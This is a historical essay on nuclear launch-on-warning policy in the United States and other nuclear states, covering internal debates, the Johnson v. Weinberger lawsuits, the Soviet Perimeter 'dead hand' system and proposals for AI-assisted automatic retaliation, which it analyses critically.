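In the early 1970s, civilian officials in Washington were still discussing launch on warning as something the country might adopt, while missile crews were already rehearsing it. Harold Brown, then a member of the delegation to the arms talks with the Soviet Union, told Kissinger in 1971 that the United States could acquire the capability fairly easily by the middle of the decade. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, later told the archive that he had practised launch on warning "a hundred times".

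Estimates of how long the crews needed differed. Analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the President's order and 11 for crews to receive, check and carry it out. The 11 minutes came from an Air Force rule that kept any crew from launching before the others were ready. Blair said the analysts were out of date and that crews needed three minutes at most. If he was right, the faster procedure gave a President eight more minutes to think.

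The Ford administration wanted the Soviet Union to believe that the United States could launch on warning, without having to admit it. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous". Kissinger answered that the government could arrange its command system so that no missile flew without presidential authority. This addressed the danger of an unauthorised launch, but not Iklé's concern, since a President could lawfully order a launch because of a false alarm. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to Moscow. The Air Force also planned to launch a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning, to prove it could be done. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defence secretary, cancelled the demonstration,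 perhaps because he expected an outcry.

Under President Carter the option entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war, despite the doubts of several of his officials. A Pentagon study of June 1978 found that the United States could already launch under attack, and that a believable threat to do so might strengthen deterrence. The study still rejected the tactic as a substitute for better-protected missiles. The tactic would require the President and all his potential successors to understand the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide almost at once. If communications with the President failed, his authority would have to pass within minutes to a survivor with the same preparation. According to the study, a President could decide that fast, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

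Brown, by then defence secretary, approved launch under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence". It became part of the SIOP on 1 October 1979, at first only for Minuteman missiles. During the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles, because SAC had persuaded Brown that a Minuteman strike could not achieve the plan's aims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch under attack as a launch after warning but before the first impact, so in official American usage it meant the same as launch on warning.

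William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, wrote the sharpest internal criticism that autumn. He objected that the warning sensors were "just not good enough" to show that an attack was aimed at the American land-based missile silos, the only case in which the option made sense. He also complained that nobody had thought hard about the targets. The missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional forces, which might provoke a major Soviet response for little gain. Finally, he warned that if the President ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy many of the American warheads in the second. Odom wanted his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to ask Brown to cancel the option, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

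The Carter administration had just finished a review of targets when Odom complained about them. The reviewers had recommended a launch-under-attack option that would strike a broad range of military targets and command posts while killing as few civilians as possible. If Odom described the new plan correctly, a President who approved it in a hurry would have ordered a different attack from the one his advisers had recommended.

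In 1980 Carter's directive on nuclear strategy, PD-59, called for preplanned options to launch vulnerable missiles on warning, but stated that launching on warning was not American policy. A Pentagon report the following year gave reason to doubt that the options would work. If a Soviet submarine attacked the American command system, the first explosions would come 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. The report found no combination of equipment and procedures that could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time, even with American forces on full alert.

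Officials had a written finding that people were too slow. If short warning by itself led governments to hand the decision to machines, it would likely have done so here. The Reagan administration instead spent heavily on communications and command posts, hoping that the people making the decision would survive. Reagan's first directive on nuclear strategy, NSDD-13, also stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It did not forbid the tactic, because Reagan wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure what the United States would do. The directive required the bombers to be ready to take off on warning.

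### Arguments for launching early and replies to them

Supporters argued that launching under attack would cost less than protecting the missiles. It required sensors, communications and procedures that the United States mostly had already. In the late 1970s, by contrast, the Pentagon planned to protect 200 new MX missiles by moving them on transporters among 5,000 shelters linked by 8,000 miles of special roads. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, Nevada and Utah refused to host the system, and the government eventually put 50 MX missiles into old Minuteman silos.

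Launching on warning might also deter the attack it was meant to answer. In January 1971 Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, argued that Soviet leaders would see little point in striking silos that could be empty when the warheads arrived. Perez added that a President would no longer have to choose between doing nothing and retaliating with whatever survived. The President could instead fire 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities, in the hope of keeping the war limited. But K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, warned that in a crisis the same capability might encourage one side or the other to act rashly. Soviet leaders expecting 300 warheads would also have to decide how to respond before they landed.

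In a 1979 article in International Security, Richard Garwin made the most developed public case for launching about 50 missiles unarmed and arming them in flight, the plan that Borning later criticised. Science for the People reported that he did not want to aim them at Soviet missiles, so the system would not enable the United States to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Garwin admitted that some risk of error would remain but thought it worth taking.

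Garwin's choice of targets avoids one of Odom's objections. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), he explained that it was useless to aim retaliation at Soviet silos because a government that had struck first would put its remaining missiles on launch under attack and fire them as soon as it detected the American response. However, the worry about false alarms applies to Garwin's plan as much as to the Pentagon's. His safeguards might make a mistaken launch less likely, but whether the remaining risk was worth taking depended on how likely a deliberate Soviet attack was.

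Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, objected to taking the risk at all, because he worried that the warning system would eventually malfunction however much engineers improved it. He said in 1980 that the fate of the world should not depend on computers. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief under Carter and an enthusiast for military electronics, said launch on warning meant "turning over the decision to start World War III". In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran strategist who wanted stronger nuclear forces, had called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but he thought the United States could "be forced" into the policy if its silos became vulnerable. So opponents of nuclear weapons were not the only people who objected.

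RAND analysts also objected in a 1979 study that launching under attack would let the Soviet Union decide when the United States used its land-based missiles. They preferred a force that could wait. John Steinbruner, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, was more concerned about the command system. He had estimated in 1981 that about 50 nuclear weapons could probably destroy the country's ability to direct its forces coherently, and he published an article criticizing launch under attack in Scientific American in 1984. If his estimate was right, better silos alone would not remove the pressure to launch early, and an attack that began with Washington might keep Garwin's 50 missiles from ever receiving their order.

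York and others also feared that the Soviet Union would copy the policy with worse sensors and computers, though it is less clear which side took up the idea first. In September 1969 Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told one of Kissinger's aides that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack. In April 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy strike landed. Gerard Smith, his American counterpart, asked whether anyone should fire on the "possibly fallible reading" of signals from such systems, and thought the risk of an unwanted war would rise. He also quoted the American defence secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt the strategy. Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet general present, told an American general that as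 a military man he should know the answer to Smith's question.

Soviet officials discussed launch on warning ten years before it entered the American war plan, and before they had the sensors for it. Under Carter, American intelligence reported that as much as 70% of the Soviet land-based force could launch in about three minutes. Blair believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans as the sensors improved, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union never had such a posture. The records show that both militaries faced the same problem and watched each other, but not that either copied the other.

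### Whether the option was the real plan

American officials have generally said that the United States can launch under attack but does not depend on it. Blair spent much of his career disputing this. He recalled that in the early 1970s "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". If crews repeatedly practise a prompt launch, and planners count on fast missiles to destroy urgent targets, a President who decides to wait must depart from the plan everyone else has prepared for. Lee Butler, the last commander of SAC, told the writer Jonathan Schell in the 1990s that planners never really accepted the idea of absorbing an attack, and built a system that drove the President towards launching before the first warhead landed.

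In a 2018 article for the Arms Control Association, Blair wrote that the launch procedure is meant to give the President sole control of the weapons and to let him respond quickly to a missile attack. These purposes conflict. Wainstein and colleagues found that Presidents had always been determined to keep the decision for themselves and reluctant to delegate it in advance. But an enemy can easily prevent a decision that only one person can make, which is a reason to make it quickly.

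Officials could reply that practising an option does not commit anyone to use it, since soldiers rehearse many plans their governments hope never to order. The submarines at sea would survive whatever happened to the silos, so the United States would still have weapons to retaliate with. That is a good answer about the weapons, but it is weaker on whether the government could still command them. Wainstein and colleagues concluded that however much the government spent, it never seemed to become more certain of controlling its forces after a nuclear attack. Until it does, the claim that the United States can safely wait is only partly true, and Blair's account of the pressure on the President is more convincing than the official one.

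### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in federal court to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported the suit. Johnson claimed that the policy took away Congress's power to declare war and gave the President's power to wage war to a computer. A district judge dismissed the case in July 1984 because it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide.

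The transcript of the Ninth Circuit hearing in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985) records one of the few public arguments before American judges about whether machines would start a nuclear war. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, said that approval by Congress would answer only the first complaint, because the President would still have given up his discretion. She excluded missile defences from the case because they destroy weapons in flight. One judge summarised her theory as describing a war in which "no human being will be involved in that decision".

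John Penrose, for the government, said he was not sure that this was her theory, and he neither confirmed nor denied that such a system existed. He said it was beside the point whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling in which the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that Congress had approved the capability by funding it. When he suggested that a nuclear launch might count as military action of limited duration, a judge answered that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". Penrose also warned that a submarine-launched missile might reach Washington in three minutes, and said the Constitution could not forbid the government to prepare for that.

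The appeals court rejected the suit in November 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. By then the war plan had included a launch-under-attack option for six years, but official confirmation first became public in the archive's 2001 collection. Secrecy prevented Johnson from showing that the option existed, though he might have lost even with that evidence, since an option is not the same as a settled policy.

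Johnson sued again, adding that the policy threatened his life and property without due process. In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing to sue because his injury was hypothetical and shared by everyone else in the country, and his knowledge of computers gave him no special right to a hearing. The court said such complaints belonged with the elected branches, but did not decide whether the case was also a political question. Neither court ruled on whether a person or a computer would make the decision to launch.

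Johnson's definition of launch on warning would have made that hard to settle even at a trial. It included any set of procedures for firing missiles after a warning and before confirmation of an actual attack. That covers a computer that fires by itself, an officer who follows a checklist and a President who decides to fire after 20 minutes of careful thought.

The declassified papers give a clearer answer than the courts did. None describes a machine with the power to launch. Computers and sensors supply the warning, and a President has to order the attack. The crews come close to following a preset rule, because they are supposed to carry out any valid order without judging the reasons for it. The President's position is harder to classify, because he would have a few minutes to choose from attacks planned in advance, on evidence he could not check himself. But the 1978 study raised concerns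 about the pressure on him because it held that he should be free to refuse, and Reagan's directive formally preserved that freedom.

York's "pre-programmed President" therefore exaggerates what the records show, though less so for a submarine attack, which might leave the President only enough time to approve a launch. *Science for the People* claimed in 1981 that launch on warning would leave the decision entirely to machines. In the same article, Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament institute, predicted more accurately that the United States would never fully automate the decision but would keep smoothing the procedures that led from a warning to a launch.

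### Missiles that stay on alert

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for this haste. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert. Crews "safed" the missiles by turning a switch in each silo that prevents the engine from igniting, so somebody has to visit the silo before its missile can be launched. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) proposed safing the remaining silo-based missiles too, and argued that this would essentially eliminate the risk of an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. That is true of the missiles in silos, but submarine crews could still launch theirs on a mistaken order.

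Defenders of the alert say that safing could make a crisis worse. If both countries had taken their missiles off alert, each might rush to put them back on first, much as the armies of 1914 rushed to mobilise. The danger is small unless a government believes it needs its silo missiles as well as its submarines. Safing protects a country mainly from its own mistakes, because the other country cannot easily see whether a switch is on or off.

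A more modest proposal would leave the missiles ready but forbid their launch on warning alone. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning* said this would change only one feature of American and Russian policy, cost almost nothing and let both sides keep deterrence. It treated launch under attack as a separate policy. The change would need no treaty, because a government that adopted it alone would immediately remove the risk of starting a war through its own false alarm. Without a treaty, however, the change would be easy to reverse in a crisis, when Borning thought governments would be most tempted to launch early. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted to remove both launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons from the President's choices. He also wanted a command system that could survive an attack, because without one a President would still be afraid to wait.

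Several Presidents have wanted less reliance on a quick launch. As a candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to fire within minutes of a warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". But since 1996 Congress had barred Presidents from taking the missiles off alert on their own authority, and the posture did not change while Bush was in office. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, but kept the capability. The National Security Archive suggests that both men may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. Joe Biden's 2022 review of nuclear policy repeated the usual position that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so.

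Brown's interim measure of 1979 has lasted more than four decades. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a critical account of the posture, describes it as allowing a launch once "multiple, independent sensors" have detected an attack, which is the rule of dual confirmation. Only the President can give the order, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, examines the extent of that power. In 1981, the Pentagon's analysts found that surprise strikes on American leaders were too fast for launch under attack. Defending against such strikes is now a priority for Golden Dome.

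## Case studies: the Soviet Perimeter system and other answers to short warning

Soviet leaders feared a sudden attack on Moscow, much as the Pentagon's analysts feared one on Washington. According to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, the journalist David Hoffman's summary of his book *The Dead Hand*, leaders from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards worried that American missiles could kill them within minutes. In response, Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. It entered service in 1985. As far as outsiders know, no other country has come as close to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but people who have studied Perimeter or worked on it still disagree about how close the Soviet Union came.

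### How Perimeter works

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending the launch order (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). After an alarm, the General Staff would arrange a conference call, probably between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The preliminary command did not launch any missiles, so the leaders could issue it on fairly weak evidence. They would then wait for confirmation, normally a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, and could still choose not to respond.

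The preliminary command also covered the possibility that the leaders would be killed, because it allowed a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three conditions. The supreme commander must have given permission in advance, the equipment must confirm that contact with him is lost, and detectors must have recorded nuclear explosions inside the country. The detectors apparently pick up seismic shocks and other effects of an explosion.

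Accounts differ on who gives the permission. According to the 2001 chapter, only the supreme commander can give it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the General Staff switched the system on by sending part of the unlocking codes to a radio station near Moscow. In an interview with the American radio network NPR, carried by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said only that somebody in the defence ministry had to switch it on.

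In an interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman said the next stage fell to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They had a checklist and had to confirm that the switch was on, that they had lost all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they had the power to launch the command rockets.

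A command rocket carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. It flies over the missile fields and broadcasts the launch order and its codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to the 2001 chapter. The order can get through even if the attack has destroyed every cable and radio mast on the ground. Missiles in silos can launch with no action by their crews, and Blair wrote that missiles on trucks would do the same.

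The Soviet Union rehearsed most of this on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair pieced together what happened from Russians who had designed and operated the system and from American officials. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow, which ordered the launch of a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The exercise showed that an order could reach a silo without passing through the officers in the field. It did not test whether the decision could be left to sensors, because the General Staff started it and no nuclear weapon exploded.

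### How automatic it was

Everyone who has described Perimeter in detail agrees that its last stage is automatic. The system bypasses all the crews who might hesitate or refuse, so any human judgement has to come from the few people who can launch the command rockets. The main dispute is over how much judgement those people exercise.

Blair's account of Perimeter leaves the human crew the least to do. A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the equipment detects the loss of contact and the explosions, composes the launch order and transmits it. In Thompson's account, the equipment makes the same checks but shuts itself off if it can still reach the defence ministry. If it can't, the ability to retaliate passes to "some junior official in a bunker". In Hoffman's account, the officers work through the checklist themselves.

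Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, published his account in 2003. Podvig used it as a source for the rule that the reserve post had to confirm nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post. Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed Yarynich, so their agreement that people remained part of the system is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

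A person in the bunker may still have had no real choice. Hoffman's book, as quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, says the officers "could launch" the rockets, while Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) says three officers "were to launch" them. The first wording describes predelegation, with some freedom to refuse, and the second describes a preset rule. Podvig said that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the officers had, though he concluded that someone in the chain of command would still have to assess the situation. An officer in a sealed bunker who had lost contact with Moscow would have had few ways to check the equipment's reports, whereas the American officers who dismissed false alarms could telephone the sensor sites.

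Several sources indicate that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In the original plan, according to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could start a timer after the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set period. The leadership rejected this because the process might be impossible to stop. Hoffman likewise said that Soviet officials drew up plans for a system without the officers but abandoned those plans as too risky. Podvig cites Soviet documents on a related idea from the 1980s, to switch on an automatic mode during a period of threat and tell the adversary. The documents show that the idea had too little support and that the system never operated this way.

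Viktor Surikov, a designer of the automatic trigger who had spent more than 30 years working on missiles, gave a similar account in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Surikov said his team had designed sensors for seismic shock, light and radiation that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

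But Korobushin had contradicted this nine months earlier, when he told the same researchers, Hines and colleagues, that Russia had a system in place that would launch all its remaining missiles even if an attack destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it, and nobody would need to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he said the system was switched off and would be turned on only in a crisis.

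Surikov is the more believable of the two. He was admitting that his own design had failed, and he had no obvious reason to invent that. Korobushin was answering a question about PD-59, Carter's directive on nuclear strategy, and wanted to show that the directive would have been futile. He may also have been thinking of the silos, where crews had no button to push. Both records are summaries that the researchers wrote from notes, and they were not public until the National Security Archive released them with *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Together with the documents Podvig cites, they make it likely that people kept the decision to launch the command rockets, but no outsider has been able to inspect the system and confirm this.

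York had feared that machines would replace leaders who could not decide quickly enough. Perimeter was meant for use if the leaders had been killed, and it would act only after nuclear explosions had occurred. An automatic version would still have taken the decision away from people, but because the Soviet command was vulnerable rather than because people think too slowly.

### What is known of it today

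Perimeter probably still exists. In 2009 Thompson said it was in place but not switched on, and that it mattered less to Russian strategy than it had to Soviet strategy. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, told a Russian weekly that the system was functioning and had even been improved. *Blessing the Bomb?*, a page on the American blog Russian Defense Policy, translates a report of the interview and points out that Yesin did not mention the sensors or say how anyone would turn the system on. Some experts believe Perimeter never included those sensors. Yesin also doubted that the system could guarantee much, because Russia would have few missiles left to launch after an American first strike.

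Two years later President Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be" (The Moscow Times, 2020). In summer 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, invoked the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with President Trump, who said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Neither remark shows whether the system is more automatic than it was in the 1980s.

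Russian doctrine has meanwhile become more permissive about launching early. The 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 version extends this to data showing a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thought the wording might be meant to keep opponents uncertain, since the reasons that led the Soviet Union to wait for explosions had not changed.

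### The argument for automatic retaliation

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a device that would kill everyone on Earth. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The device would cost perhaps $10 billion and sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. Kahn considered coding errors important, but apart from them the machine seemed an ideal deterrent, because no Soviet leader could attack and hope to survive.

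Kahn invented the Doomsday Machine to show what was wrong with treating deterrence as the only goal. It made deterrence as likely as possible to work, but if deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people and do so "too automatically", with nobody able to make a final decision. Giving the trigger to a person would not solve the problem, Kahn argued, because no government would pay billions of dollars to give a few individuals that much power over the world. An opponent might also find the machine more provoking than an attack. Kahn thought that most leaders would rather give in to an enemy or accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy one.

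He also imagined a version that would enforce a list of lesser offences, which the United States would publish as a criminal code for the Soviet Union. The computer would destroy the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would build its own machine and hurry to publish a code first. The two codes would conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building such a machine.

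Perimeter is closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, which destroys only the two enemies, than to his Doomsday Machine. It also avoids some of his objections to the Doomsday Machine, because the Soviet government meant to switch it on only in a crisis and probably kept people in the bunker. But Perimeter could still respond far out of proportion to the attack. If a few nuclear weapons exploded in the Soviet Union and cut communications while some leaders survived, the conditions for a massive reply might be met just as those leaders were trying to stop the war.

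#### Whether a guaranteed reply lets leaders wait

Thompson made the best case for Perimeter. He argued that it "was built to deter the Soviet Union" from acting on a false warning. A general secretary who has ten minutes to respond to radar signals might order a launch because he expects to be killed before he can retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he knows that the forces will retaliate without him, so he can wait to see whether the warning is true. Thompson thought the system had made the world safer overall.

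The reasoning is sound if the leader trusts the system and if it is less likely to make a mistake than he is. Perimeter did well on the second condition. A faulty radar or satellite alone could not meet its requirements, which also included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. This was a much stricter test than the dual confirmation American planners relied on.

There is less evidence that Soviet leaders trusted Perimeter. No published document describes a leader who waited because of it, and the people who knew the Soviet forces best disagree on whether waiting was the plan. Podvig found that a government commission in the late 1960s had considered launch on warning and chosen to ride out an attack. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. By this account, Moscow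 had decided to wait long before Perimeter was ready. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter neared service, the military began preparing to launch sooner, after the first explosions but during the attack.

Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the real plan was to strike first, because well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Korobushin said the plan was to launch before the first warhead landed. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before impact, an order would take 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles would be ready in 60 seconds. That left the leaders almost 13 minutes to decide. If senior people still wanted to launch early when Perimeter would let them launch late, the system had not removed the pressure on them, though it may have done so for Brezhnev's successors.

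By keeping Perimeter secret, the Soviet Union also lost the benefit Kahn had seen in an automatic reply. In the earlier example of a well-protected force with a vulnerable command, an attacker who sees an even chance of paralysing that command expects to lose 57.5 by striking first. If a system like Perimeter cut the chance to one in ten, the expected loss would rise to 87.5, and the attacker would need to be much surer that war was coming before it struck. The system can have this effect only on an attacker who knows about it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, had never heard of it. Thompson attributed the secrecy partly to habit, since the Soviet military kept such things even from its own arms negotiators, and partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system.

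#### An American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They thought that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shortening the response time so much that a President might be unable to decide and send the order. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the President had made in advance.

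Such a system would be less cautious than Perimeter, which was designed to wait for nuclear explosions, because it would have to act on warning to save time. A false alarm that met its conditions would start a war, with nobody in a position to notice the mistake. Lowther and McGiffin were in effect recommending what York had criticized as a "pre-programmed President".

American submarines at sea weaken the case for their proposal, because they can retaliate without having to launch within minutes. The command system is the weak point, but a President could adopt the Soviet remedy without the automation by authorizing a protected reserve post to act after an attack has killed the leaders. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the United States committed in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keeping a human in the loop.

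Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, illustrated the risk of error with the flight-control software that caused fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and with the automated trading that helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the stock market within minutes in 2010. An enemy or a terrorist group might also hack the launch system, either to start a war or to prevent retaliation. They thought a system that learned from data would be more dangerous than one with fixed rules, because its owners might not understand how it reached a decision.

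Schwartz and Horowitz took seriously the argument that automation can make nuclear threats more credible. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer can be programmed to launch anyway, so a leader who hands it the decision may be able to make the threat convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that Russia might use this for conquest, for example by invading Estonia and announcing that its missiles would launch automatically if NATO intervened. In their survey experiment, British members of parliament were somewhat more willing to back down when the threat was automated.

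However, a government would struggle to prove that it has given up control. It will not publish its source code, leaders dislike giving up important decisions, and a state that gains from being thought automatic has a strong incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz replied that even a modest chance that the system was real might frighten an opponent. That is plausible, but it means a bluff could provide much of the benefit, so the argument gives a government little reason to accept the dangers of building a real system.

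The credibility of an automatic threat also depends on leaders being unable to cancel the launch, since an opponent may otherwise expect them to do so. But then they also cannot stop a launch that results from a faulty sensor or one they regret. The Soviet leadership apparently faced this choice over the timer and kept the ability to stop a launch.

### How other countries responded

The United States relied more on people. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or made reaching him impossible. President Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968. Blair, who called these arrangements an American "version of the doomsday machine", wrote that forms of them lasted until at least the mid-1980s. The usual conditions, nuclear explosions on American soil and a loss of contact with national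 leaders, were much like Perimeter's, but a general with staff and radios judged whether they had been met.

From February 1961 to July 1990, the Air Force kept a command aircraft called Looking Glass in the air at all times with a general on board. From 1967, its crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if an attack had destroyed the control centres on the ground. Thompson called it the closest American parallel to Perimeter, except that the United States told the Soviet Union about it. The United States also had command rockets, which were Minuteman missiles that would broadcast a recorded launch order. Crews would receive the order and carry it out, whereas Perimeter could launch the missiles directly. Korobushin remembered American "flying command centers" with a recording of the President's voice, probably mixing up the aircraft and the rockets. He said that the Soviet Union had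 developed something similar but better in 1977. If so, Perimeter partly imitated a system that kept people in charge.

Predelegation is also dangerous because it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and a general may misread the situation as badly as a machine. It also depends on trust between politicians and soldiers, which Soviet leaders lacked. Their system required several people to agree and bypassed officers in the field. Podvig wrote that Soviet engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with an asteroid. A government that fears its own officers has a reason to automate besides speed.

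#### Britain and France

Until the late 1960s, Britain's main nuclear force was a fleet of bombers that had to take off within the few minutes' warning that radar could give of a missile attack. Royal Navy submarines took over in 1969, and at least one has been at sea ever since. For most of the time since the Cold War, the submarines' missiles have been at several days' notice to fire.

Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, and the crew locks it in a safe. The commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government and that both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place are dead. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In the letter, the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate, not to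 retaliate, to use his own judgement or to place the submarine under an ally's command. The crew can carry out an order to retaliate because the missiles do not need a code from London.

Perimeter and the British letters solve nearly the same problem. In both, a leader gives instructions in advance, and officers in a bunker or submarine act on them after contact is lost and there are signs of destruction. But a submarine commander can spend days listening for signs of life, and his instructions may be to do nothing. He can also use common sense, which sensors lack, although he might still be wrong. Britain could choose this arrangement because an enemy could not find its submarines and its governments trusted naval officers with weapons they could fire on their own.

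France began with bombers as well, and in 1971 it added missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in the south-east. There were only 18, so an attacker could have destroyed them with a small part of its force, and this gave France its strongest reason to launch early. France closed the silos in 1996 and now relies on submarines, one of which is always at sea, and on missiles carried by aircraft. Only the President can order their use. The government keeps secret what would happen if an attack killed him, so outsiders don't know how much authority submarine commanders would then have.

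#### China

For decades China relied on an even slower response. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it long kept most of its warheads stored separately from its missiles. Chinese leaders accepted that an attack might destroy much of their small force. They expected that the chance of a few missiles surviving in tunnels or on the road would deter an enemy. This approach kept the decision to launch with the leadership and made a launch on a false alarm almost impossible.

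China now appears to be changing its approach. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe work towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after its sensors detected an attack but before the warheads landed. According to the December 2025 report, China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, and its satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Chinese military writers argued in 2013 that such a launch would be consistent with China's promise not to strike first.

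China is the best recent evidence that the pressure York described is real. More accurate American weapons and better missile defences threaten China's ability to retaliate, and it has responded in part by preparing to launch faster. However, the Pentagon has an interest in describing the Chinese threat as serious, and the American case shows that a state can build the sensors and silos for early launch without deciding to depend on them. No published evidence shows that China plans to let a computer give the launch order.

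#### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have the least time to respond. Delhi and Islamabad are less than 700 kilometres apart, and a ballistic missile would cover that distance in about seven minutes. If, as in the American estimates, detecting and checking the launch took three minutes and carrying out an order took another three, a leader would have one minute to hear the facts and decide.

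Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have an automatic launch system, though they should have been the first to adopt one if short warning forced states to hand decisions to machines. Nor is either known to have the satellites that launch on warning would need. Both have traditionally kept warheads separate from most missiles in peacetime. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and has said that it has alternative chains of command for retaliation. Pakistan makes no such promise, but its officials insist that a central authority would control every weapon. Because they would have so little time, both governments have had to plan to survive an attack and respond later.

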